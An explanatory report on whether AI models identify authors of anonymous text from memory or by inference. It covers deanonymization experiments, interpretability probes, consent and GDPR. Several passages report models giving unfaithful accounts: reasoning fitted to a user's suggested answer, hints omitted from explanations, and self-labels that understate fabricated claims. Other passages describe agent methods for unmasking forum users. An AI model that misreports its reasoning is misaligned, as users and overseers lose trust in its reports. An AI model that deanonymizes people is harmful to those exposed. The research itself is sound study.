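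A tester could separate the two explanations by collecting similar unpublished passages by other columnists and counting how often Claude names Piper as the author. If it names her for 2% of them and for nearly all of her own, a habit of naming her explains very little of its success. If it names her for 40% of them, five correct answers on her own writing are much weaker evidence that it recognized her.

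### Replications and failures

Other writers repeated the test with mixed results. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to name her. It needed fewer words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some of the most specific biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a success with a passage from Tom Chivers's 2019 book, but this is a weaker test because the book may have been in the training data.

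The blog post *Claude knows who you are* describes a better control for topic. On April 17, 2026, its author wrote a passage about a grappling move, believing that the training data contained perhaps three passing comments linking him with the sport. Claude reliably named him. However, he also told the model in his prompt that it had identified him before, which hints at someone who has published writing and is interested in such experiments. This introduction alone did not produce his name when he tested it, but it could still have helped Claude choose among a few candidates.

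A single correct guess can also be luck. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* repeated each question with no system instructions and no memory files. For one message in Finnish, Claude named another Finnish writer instead of the author in 23 of 30 runs. In the discussion *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one participant reports worse results than with Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples, and another thinks the outcome depends on quirks of post-training, the later stage when a company trains a model to act as an assistant. If so, a model that fails to name someone may still have stored a good deal about their writing.

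### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reported a much larger test. It mainly used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Such conferences keep reviewers' names secret, and these reviews were never made public either. One of the researchers, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran all the experiments on these reviews himself, with approval from his university's ethics board. The group published only aggregate results.

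Each model received one review at a time and had to name the author without web search, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. The scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable's score was 50.2%.

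Repeatedly guessing the same few names can't produce such scores. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so the average reviewer wrote about 0.03% of them, and a model that always gave the same name would almost always be wrong. Account details can't explain the scores either, since one person ran all the queries. The researchers avoided coding tools for nearly all their tests of human authors because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person.

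The group also tested texts published after Opus 5.5's release on September 22, 2026, which that model could not have trained on. Fable 5.2, whose training data runs to June 2026, named a co-author of 46% of 120 research papers, the username behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments and the writers of 32% of 206 stories. It scored only 21% on 1,559 published peer reviews, mostly from fields other than AI, partly because AI appears to have written about half of them. Without the reviews that a detection program labeled as AI-written, it scored 39%.

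Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1% across five runs of the Reddit test. Fable was right in all five runs for a quarter of the comments and wrong in all five for 63%, so most of its correct answers were not due to chance variation between runs.

### Subject, citations and style

A review might give its author away by what it discusses, whom it cites or how it is worded. Desai and colleagues tested how much a model can do with the subject alone, using 34 new papers on language processing that the detection program had labeled human. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name an early-career and a senior researcher who work on the problem. They then gave it the full text and asked for the likeliest junior and senior authors. These are the shares of papers for which it named at least one real co-author:

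| What Opus 5.5 received | Named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

Desai and colleagues correctly conclude that subject knowledge alone doesn't explain the score for the full text. But the remaining 23 points, or eight papers, aren't a measure of style, because the full text adds methods, arguments and citations as well as more of the authors' prose. An abstract also already contains some of their style.

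Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also used titles and abstracts, but gave older open models five candidates to choose from. The better model picked the right author 42% of the time. They compare this with 11% for human researchers, but the 20% expected from random guessing is a better baseline.

The models' success depended on the other four candidates. When those candidates came from unrelated fields, a shortlist averaging 1.8 names included the author 84% of the time. When they were close matches from the research database OpenAlex, a shortlist averaging 2.8 names included the author about 51% of the time. Random shortlists of the same average length would have included the author 56% of the time. These models could recognize a research area from an abstract but apparently couldn't tell closely matched researchers apart.

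A paper's subject is much weaker evidence of who reviewed it than of who wrote it, because many people could review the same paper. For 789 published reviews not labeled as AI-written, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. Most of the identifying information was therefore in the review, which includes the reviewer's opinions and technical knowledge as well as their style.

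Reviewers who cite their own papers are easy to identify. In the published reviews, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the rest. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation. If self-citations were as rare at ICML, they could account for at most about 7 of Fable's 55 points.

To see how much depended on style, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts so that the wording would reveal less about the author while the meaning stayed the same. They rewrote each text twice and averaged the results. These are the scores for Opus 5.5:

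| Kind of text | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six volunteers | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting made little difference for papers, so their content seems enough to identify most of the authors the model can name. It made the most difference for the volunteers' reviews, where style probably matters more. The rewriting may have removed some identifying details or left traces of style, so the drop is only a rough estimate of how much the model relied on style. The researchers did not rewrite the ICML reviews.

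Rewriting a text with AI only partly helps its author stay anonymous. Opus 5.5 named the author for 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and for an average of 27.5 after AI rewrote the stories.

### Asking a model whom it knows

If the model needs a stored profile of the writer, it should most accurately identify people who appear often in its training data. Outsiders can't search that data, so Desai and colleagues gave the models names or usernames without any text and asked them to rate each person's familiarity from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the answers.

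Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, but 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 44% of comments from Reddit accounts it rated 1.5 or higher, and 4% of comments from accounts it rated lower. Its ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for an account's posting activity over a year.

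Fable also identified people more often when more direct measures showed greater exposure. It named the account behind 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing in the same forum during an earlier 12-month period, and 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts. For the ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This count correlated at 0.31 with how often Fable identified the person, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the person had published.

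These are correlations, and well-known people differ from others in ways besides exposure. They may write more distinctive reviews or cite themselves more often. A model that guesses a famous name whenever it can't identify the author would also be right sometimes, but only about famous people. Such guesses could add a little to the 76%, but they can't account for most of it when there are so many reviewers to choose from. Retraining the model without one reviewer's public writing would be a more decisive test.

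An experiment on imitation gives further evidence that the models have stored profiles of individual writers. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style, for 565 accounts in all. They then showed Opus each invented comment without the username and asked who had written it. The accounts fell into four groups:

| Accounts | Imitation traced to the right person |
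|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified from real comments | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

The prompt contained nothing the person had written, so the recognizable features of the imitations must have come from the weights or, in a few cases, from the username. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so a human reader might not have seen any resemblance. The table also shows that a model can rate a person as familiar without storing enough to recognize their writing.

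### What the model had memorized

Desai and colleagues' results separate memory of a text from memory of its author. The models could not have memorized who wrote an ICML review, because neither the review nor the author's name was ever public. But in more than half of the cases, Fable had stored enough about the author to connect them to the review. This counts as memorized information about the person under the definition of memorization used for training records, because general patterns in language would not make one name more likely than thousands of others.

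The profile may consist of many small associations between a name and certain subjects, arguments, favorite references or habits of punctuation, rather than a passage that an extraction test could recover. Some of it may come from what other people have written about the person. A newspaper interview about Alda's views on knee surgery could help a model connect her with an unsigned text on the same subject.

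The reviews were never in the training data, so they can't be deleted from it. Deleting the reviewers' papers, blog posts and forum comments would probably make the reviewers harder to identify, but only for models trained afterward, and it would also leave those models with less information about the research. For Alda, the developer would have to remove her whole blog and perhaps the interview, even if neither contains anything private.

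### Recall with hints and with more reasoning

For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, the researchers added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt. Fable's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible accuracy was 84.1%, because the list left out people who had declined to appear on it. The list contains names but no writing samples, so for many of the reviews that Fable had previously attributed to the wrong person, its weights held enough information to pick the right name from a list but not enough to produce it without one. Hubble's models also recovered planted facts more easily when the prompt gave them more help.

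Longer reasoning had a similar effect for people who were only a little familiar to the model. The test used 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts at different reasoning settings. For accounts that Fable rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on accounts in this range. For very familiar accounts, Fable scored 88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it scored 8% at the highest setting and 0% at all the others.

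The gain from reasoning may come from searching memory rather than from inferring the answer from the text. If it came from inference, we would expect the unfamiliar accounts to benefit too, since their comments also contain clues. Desai and colleagues compare the pattern to questions about obscure facts, where reasoning helps models recall what they have stored only weakly. The model may first produce a forum or profession, then names of people in it, until it reaches the right one.

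### Confidence and refusals

The models also gave a confidence level with each answer. On the newly published texts, Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. It was underconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. DeepSeek was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

Desai and colleagues describe the confident answers as almost always right. Only 0.3% of Fable's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. At the 25% threshold, however, about one in eight of the people named had not written the text, and wrong answers above that threshold made up about 3% of all answers. The share of named people who are wrongly identified could be much higher in practice. Suppose an employer uses the model to check 1,000 anonymous complaints from people the model has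 never read about, and the model makes such mistakes at the same 3% rate. It would name about 30 people above the threshold, and none of them would have written the complaint.

Fable refused more often when testers used Claude Code than when they used the API. It gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. A tester who used only Claude Code would therefore have underestimated how many people Fable could identify. In a separate comparison, Fable's most common reason for refusing was the harm of accusing the wrong person.

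### Searching for the author

A model can also identify people it has not memorized if it can look them up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so most anonymous users would be harder to find.

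In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarized what each account revealed about its owner, and a program turned the summaries into lists of numbers and found the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. Other models then chose the most likely match, checked it and gave a confidence level. At a threshold where 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the full method found 45.1% of the people. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compared features such as city and employer found 0.1%.

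These methods rely mainly on what people say about their lives and interests, whereas specialists in stylometry usually try to remove the effect of subject matter. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. They correctly matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more in both, with 90% of the proposed matches correct.

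This differs from the ICML test in where the information about the person comes from. Desai and colleagues put only the unsigned text in the context, so the model had to identify the author from its weights. With web search or a set of candidate profiles, the identity can also come from the context. Removing Alda's blog from the training data might stop a model from naming her unaided, but it wouldn't stop an agent from finding the blog online and comparing it with her complaint.

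Lermen and colleagues' models may also have used some recall. The researchers suspect that most training collections include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memorization can't explain all their results because the models did better with more reasoning. But Desai and colleagues found that reasoning can improve recall of little-known people, which weakens this argument. A more direct check would be to turn off web search, give the model the same 338 summaries and count how many of the 226 people it can still name.

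## Evidence from inside the model and from its own account

The tests described so far compare a model's output across different people, texts or training runs. Someone who has the weights can also examine the calculation behind a single answer. Anyone can ask the model how it knew, which takes a few seconds but is much less reliable.

### Features for known and unknown names

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers rarely mean anything individually, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognize.

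Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every feature:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

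A few features scored highly for all four kinds of name, and the best were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of the smaller model. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The changes were large, about twice the usual size of the hidden state, and they had less effect in bigger models.

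If Alda's name activated the "known" feature, that would be some evidence that the model had learned about her, but it would not show that the model had learned her home town. The labels are also imperfect, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because an unknown name would be labelled "known" if the model correctly guessed two facts about the person, such as Alda's country and home town.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Its "can't answer" features were active by default for any question, and only a familiar name suppressed them. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Inducing a refusal was harder, since activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model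 from answering about Michael Jordan.

A name can be familiar even if the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer instead. An answer can also be part recall and part guess. "Basketball" got support both from features specific to Jordan and from a general pathway that promotes the name of any sport.

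### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much an answer depends on one hidden state. The tester runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks how the output changes.

Suppose the model reads "Sólrún Brandsdóttir works as a", about the invented singer it knows well, and then the same words with a similar name it doesn't know. The tester measures how strongly it prefers "singer" to "nurse" by subtracting one log-probability from the other. The result is 4.0 for Sólrún and 0.5 for the unknown name. The tester then repeats the second run, but in layer 10 replaces the hidden state at the end of the name with the one from Sólrún's run. The preference rises to 3.3:

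share recovered = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80

Copying the hidden state at "works" instead raises the preference only to 0.6, a share of 0.03. So in layer 10, most of the information that favors "singer" is at the name. In a late layer, the tester would probably find it at the last word of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues patched Gemma 2 and found that early attention heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads extract facts from there and move them to the end of the prompt.

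The same method can compare recall with inference. If the prompt is "Sólrún Brandsdóttir slept on the tour bus. She works as a", the tester can replace the hidden state at her name with one for an unknown name, and separately replace the states at "tour bus" with ones for "night bus". A bigger drop from the first change would point to recall, and a bigger drop from the second would point to inference. The comparison is imperfect because the states at "tour bus" can already contain information about Sólrún from earlier in the sentence. If the bus comes before the name, the state at her name can contain information about the bus instead.

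Some researchers have looked for parts of a model that specialize in one source of answers. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes "memory heads", which favor a stored answer, and "in-context heads", which favor a conflicting answer in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening a single head could flip some answers, though pushing the model toward the stored answer was harder. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling recall circuits lowered factual accuracy by 15% and left reasoning unaffected. But the test had only 30 recall questions, so the drop was five answers at most. Its reasoning questions were mainly puzzles from a linguistics competition, which have little in common with working out someone's home town from a letter.

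For people the model knows, remembering and inferring may not be separable. The blog post *Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context* examines how Llama 3.1 responds to the name of Mary Mallon, the cook known as "Typhoid Mary". The effect of recognizing her on the model's answers varied with how plausible the spread of disease was in the scenario and how closely the story matched her life, so what the model had stored about her changed how it used the text.

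### Classifiers for memory and context

Patching takes a separate experiment for each answer. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could in principle label every answer as the model writes it.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built training data for such a probe from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model could produce a name without seeing the passage it came from. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to supply it from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in for the model to copy. On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes achieved F1 scores of up to 0.96. A classifier that read only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probes' performance.

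The probes did worse when the researchers placed the right answer in an unrelated passage, where the model presumably still had to rely on memory. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's to 0.54, close to chance. Both had partly learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the text. This weakens Brink and colleagues' conclusion that models usually rely on the context when they could use either source. The probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context in such cases, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, and a probe that reacts to visible answers would produce much the same figure.

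A bigger problem for a question about Alda is that these probes learn to tell whether a model is copying a name from the text or producing one that isn't in it. Her letter never mentions "Reykjavík", so a model that inferred the town from the letter would also be producing a name that isn't there. The probes' training data has no separate label for such an inference, or for a guess based on her surname.

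Probes can also appear to work for trivial reasons, such as differences in wording. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a single direction in the hidden states of a small Qwen model that separated 200 math problems from 200 trivia questions with an AUC of 1.00. A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99. After further training, a new probe still separated the two groups perfectly, but the direction had turned by about 63 degrees on average. A tester would therefore need to recheck a probe after every model update.

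### When the signal points to the wrong place

Even when a probe works, the model may not depend on the layer where it works best. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how a document in the prompt changes a model's hidden states, and used the change to predict whether the document had been in the training data. In Llama 3.1, layer 28 gave the best single-layer prediction. Adding random noise to that layer lowered the AUC by only 0.001, and adding it to layers 25 to 31 together lowered it by 0.021. The information was apparently spread over many layers, so the others could make up for the damage. In one Qwen model, however, noise in a single early layer lowered the AUC by 0.300.

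Activation patching also failed to detect the signal. Replacing the hidden state at the last token changed the AUC by less than 0.01, probably because later layers could recover the information from other tokens. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. If a developer found Alda's phone number most readable in layer 28 and erased it there, the model might still produce it.

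It is also unclear what the signal represents. Across nine models, the method's AUC was 0.71 to 0.95 on WikiMIA, the benchmark in which an article's label can nearly be predicted from its age. In this test, the supposed non-members dated from after February 2018, so models released in 2024 may well have trained on many of them. Matching the articles by topic preserved most of the signal but didn't remove the difference in age. On MIMIR, which avoids the date problem, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, although MIMIR's labels may also be wrong for these models. Yu and colleagues say their method can't determine whether a particular answer came from memory or context.

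All of these experiments need access to hidden states, and nearly all used open models much smaller than today's leading assistants. If Alda complains about a commercial assistant, only its developer can run these experiments. Influence functions need the same access.

### Reasons written after the answer

When an assistant is asked why it answered "Reykjavík", it generates the explanation like any other text, with its answer already in the context. An explanation can be convincing just by fitting the question and the answer. It may also be accurate, since the model can draw on its hidden states from when it answered, but the model has no record of which training documents contributed. It could cite Alda's surname as the reason even if it had learned the town from her player profile.

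The Anthropic researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku fitting its reasoning to an answer the user had suggested. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked out 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, and the researchers could see from its active features that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get there. When they suggested other results, the model changed its written steps to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it described.

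An explanation can also leave out information the model has registered. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and kept only the cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe could still identify from the hidden states which answer the hint had favored. This worked even when the model chose a different answer, so the result shows that the model registered the hint, not that the hint determined its answer. Similarly, if a chat product adds Alda's location to the context, the assistant might use it but mention only her surname in its explanation.

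Even when a model writes out reasoning before its answer, it may have recalled the answer rather than inferred it. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning improves answers to simple factual questions mostly by helping the model recall. The written steps rarely derive the answer and often just list related facts, which make the stored answer easier to retrieve.

### When a model says it does or doesn't know someone

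A model may have stored facts about Alda even if it answers that it doesn't know her. Developers train chat models to decline when they lack information, and some also train them to protect people's privacy. Ferrando and colleagues used the "unknown" feature to make a model decline to answer even though its weights contained the facts. The blog post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that Llama 3.1's internal representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to decline.

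A model's claim to know someone is no more reliable. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew various names, and it leaned toward "Yes" even for names it didn't know. Hidden states were somewhat more informative. In a related Gemma chat model, a feature measured just before the answer separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.73.

Self-reports can still be useful if the tester has something to compare them with. In the author-identification study, for example, a model's familiarity ratings predicted whose writing it could recognize. A tester could ask an assistant whether it knows Alda and each of 99 invented Icelandic physiotherapists. If it claims to know Alda and 40 of the invented ones, its "yes" for Alda is weak evidence, and the conformal test gives p = (1 + 40) / 100 = 0.41. If it claims to know only Alda, p is 0.01. To check a "no" for Alda,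 the tester could ask about equally obscure people for whom the model has correctly stated facts that are hard to guess. If it denies knowing them too, its "no" is not evidence that it doesn't remember Alda.

### Models grading their own claims

*The Personalization Mirage* has models label their own claims about a user as grounded, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated, then compares those labels with an outside judge's. The researchers used 150 mostly invented users, of whom a third fit common stereotypes, a third defied them and a third did neither. Given three facts about each user, the models completed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home, and then labeled their claims. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, independently labeled 143,616 claims in the same responses. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a human about 95% of the time on whether a claim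 was acceptable (grounded or reasonably inferred).

Depending on the model, the judge classed 35% to 49% of claims as stereotyped or fabricated. The rate was 27% for the gift task and 58% for the home task. Asking a model to describe someone's home from three unrelated facts encourages it to make things up, so these rates don't show how often models do so in ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked the models just to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

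The models' own counts were a poor guide to which of them invented most. These are the shares of claims labeled as stereotyped or fabricated for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Model's own labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-8B reported the fewest unsupported claims, although it made the most. The researchers suggest that the models differ in how strictly they label claims. A lenient model labels almost everything a reasonable inference, so a low count of unsupported claims may only reflect lenient labeling.

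Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60, which the study calls an inversion. That word is too strong for a sample of 12 models and a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to +0.06. Much of the effect comes from the two oldest or smallest models at the top of the table. Without them, the correlation calculated from the study's figures is −0.33, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that a model's own count doesn't show whether it invents more or less than another model.

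Within a single model, the labels were more useful. The share of claims that a model marked as unsupported in a response helped predict whether the judge rated that response in the worse half of the model's responses, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.83. A developer could use this share to decide which responses to check first.

None of the four labels covers recall, so if the user were Sólrún and the model correctly recalled where she lives, the judge should call the claim fabricated.

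Saved memory makes the source of a claim even harder to trace. In a small pilot with two of the invented users, the models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred details per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one user's profile even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encouraged the profiles to grow. But once a product saves such a guess, a model that repeats it in a later chat may appear to be relying on something the user said.

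## Consent, data rights and liability

A person who objects to an assistant's answer may have several legal claims, and each needs different evidence about where the answer came from. Suppose an assistant tells a stranger that Alda grew up in Reykjavík and, falsely, that she lost her license to practice as a physiotherapist. A lawyer might ask these questions:

| Legal question | Evidence needed about the source |
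|---|---|
| Could the company lawfully train on her player profile? | That the profile was in the training data, whether or not the model remembers it |
| Does the model itself contain her personal data? | That someone could get the data out of the model with reasonable effort |
| Could someone lawfully have the assistant analyze her letter? | That the letter was in the context |
| Must the company correct a false claim about her? | Often none, if the claim is false and about her |
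| Must the company pay her damages? | Often how the error arose and what the company did to prevent it |

An outsider will struggle to prove that a person's profile was in the training data. Membership tests have no known error rate for a commercial model, so the proof usually has to come from the company's own records.

### Consent to training and consent to analysis

If a company trains a model on Alda's blog, this may affect what the model tells any user about her for as long as it is in use. A user can also paste one of her letters into a chat and ask what it reveals about her, which requires no training data about her. Consent to one use doesn't imply consent to the other. For example, she might not mind a company training on her public posts but object strongly if her employer used an assistant to guess from her emails whether she was pregnant.

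Companies in Europe often train models on personal data without relying on consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows this if a company needs the data for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Meta planned to train on the public data of all its adult European users from May 27, 2025 unless they objected, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI).

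Four days before the training began, a court in Cologne refused a consumer organization's request to stop it. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that the court found all three conditions met and accepted that AI needs broad European data to suit European languages and cultures. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch criticizes the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish data protection authority issued the night before the hearing.

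Other people can also share what Alda has kept private. In its information on objecting, which Pesch reproduces, Meta promises not to train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. If a friend uses the AI to transcribe a voice message from Alda, Meta may train on it without Alda knowing that the friend shared it.

The law does little to make people ask before they paste someone else's text into an assistant. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a friend who shows Alda's letter to an assistant out of curiosity usually doesn't need her permission under that law. The exemption doesn't cover an employer or the company that runs the assistant, but that company can rarely tell who wrote a pasted letter or what the writer agreed to.

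To name the author of an unsigned review, a model needs both the review and stored information about the author. A researcher could be content for companies to train on published papers and for a conference to check reviews with AI, without having agreed to be identified by combining the two.

### Which inferences users accept

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, researchers asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States about inferences from their own chats. The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that listed what a model could infer about them. Each then rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves. The rest were those the tool scored as most sensitive.

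Average comfort across the 215 ratings was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise mattered as well as intrusiveness. Intrusive inferences averaged 3.2 when people had expected them and 1.7 when they came as a surprise. One woman didn't dispute the tool's suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but it startled her because she hadn't expected anyone to work it out from her chats.

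Participants were much more likely to mind an inference that was wrong. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate (9%) and 22 of the about 34 they rated as inaccurate. Some mistakes came from text that wasn't about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Others had shared an account with someone whose messages ended up in their profile. An assistant could make the same mistake with Alda's letter and conclude that her friend grew up in Reykjavík.

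Participants' comfort also varied with who would use an inference and for what purpose. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later chats, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the participant's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings which mattered more. Participants least wanted to share inferences about relationships.

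Eighteen people who know AI well can't represent the public, and ChatGPT itself may not make or keep the inferences that the researchers' tool produced. A bigger gap for the question of consent is that the ratings came only from users, not from the partners, managers and friends they had written about. A user's comfort with an inference about a relationship doesn't show how the other person in it would feel.

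### Whether a model itself contains personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Alda's player profile is personal data when it is in a training file, but lawyers disagree about whether the model's weights also contain personal data. If they do, everyone who stores a copy of the model has duties under the GDPR, and Alda's rights to see, correct and erase her data may extend to the model. If they don't, her rights cover only the training data, users' prompts and the assistant's answers.

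The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) took the second view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each is to follow the others. The authority argued that neither the fragments nor these likelihoods relate to a particular Mia Müller, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which points to one device or car and so to its owner. It did not think extraction attacks changed this, because they take expertise, money and usually access to the training data, and the law counts only means of identification that are legal and don't require disproportionate effort.

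The argument about fragments is weak, because single bits in an ordinary database don't relate to anyone either. The information someone can get out of the whole is what matters. The argument about effort was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now that a model can name the author of an unpublished review without any attack. Research on guessed email addresses does support the authority's point that a plausible personal detail in an answer doesn't prove memorization.

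The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national authorities agree on common positions, reached a different conclusion in December 2024. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though it no longer looks like the original text. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, considering all the means that someone might reasonably use:

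- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

National authorities decide whether each model is anonymous, using the developer's documentation. A model built to answer questions about particular people in its training data can't be anonymous.

Read literally, this test doesn't require the model to have remembered anything. If Alda's profile was in the training data and the model guesses "Reykjavík" from her surname, the user has obtained personal data about someone in the training data, even if her profile contributed nothing to the guess. The opinion also covers inaccurate data that a model inferred statistically. A narrower reading would count only information that her data added to the weights, which better fits the opinion's description of absorbed information.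 Under that reading, the right evidence would come from comparing models trained with and without her profile, or from estimating the difference with less compute.

Several lawyers agree with the EDPB or go further. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that a model that has memorized personal data can itself be personal data, so that rights of access, correction and erasure apply to its weights. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection authority, Pesch (2025) takes the same view of publicly available general-purpose models. Pesch points out that a chatbot user may need only a question beginning "Who is" to obtain personal data.

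Another law firm, VISCHER, takes a position in between. According to its *Language models with and without personal data*, a model contains only the few personal data it has memorized because they appeared often in training, and retrieving them takes the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. On this view, the same model could contain personal data about the famous singer Sólrún but none about Alda, and a public chatbot could raise problems that a translation tool built on the same model doesn't.

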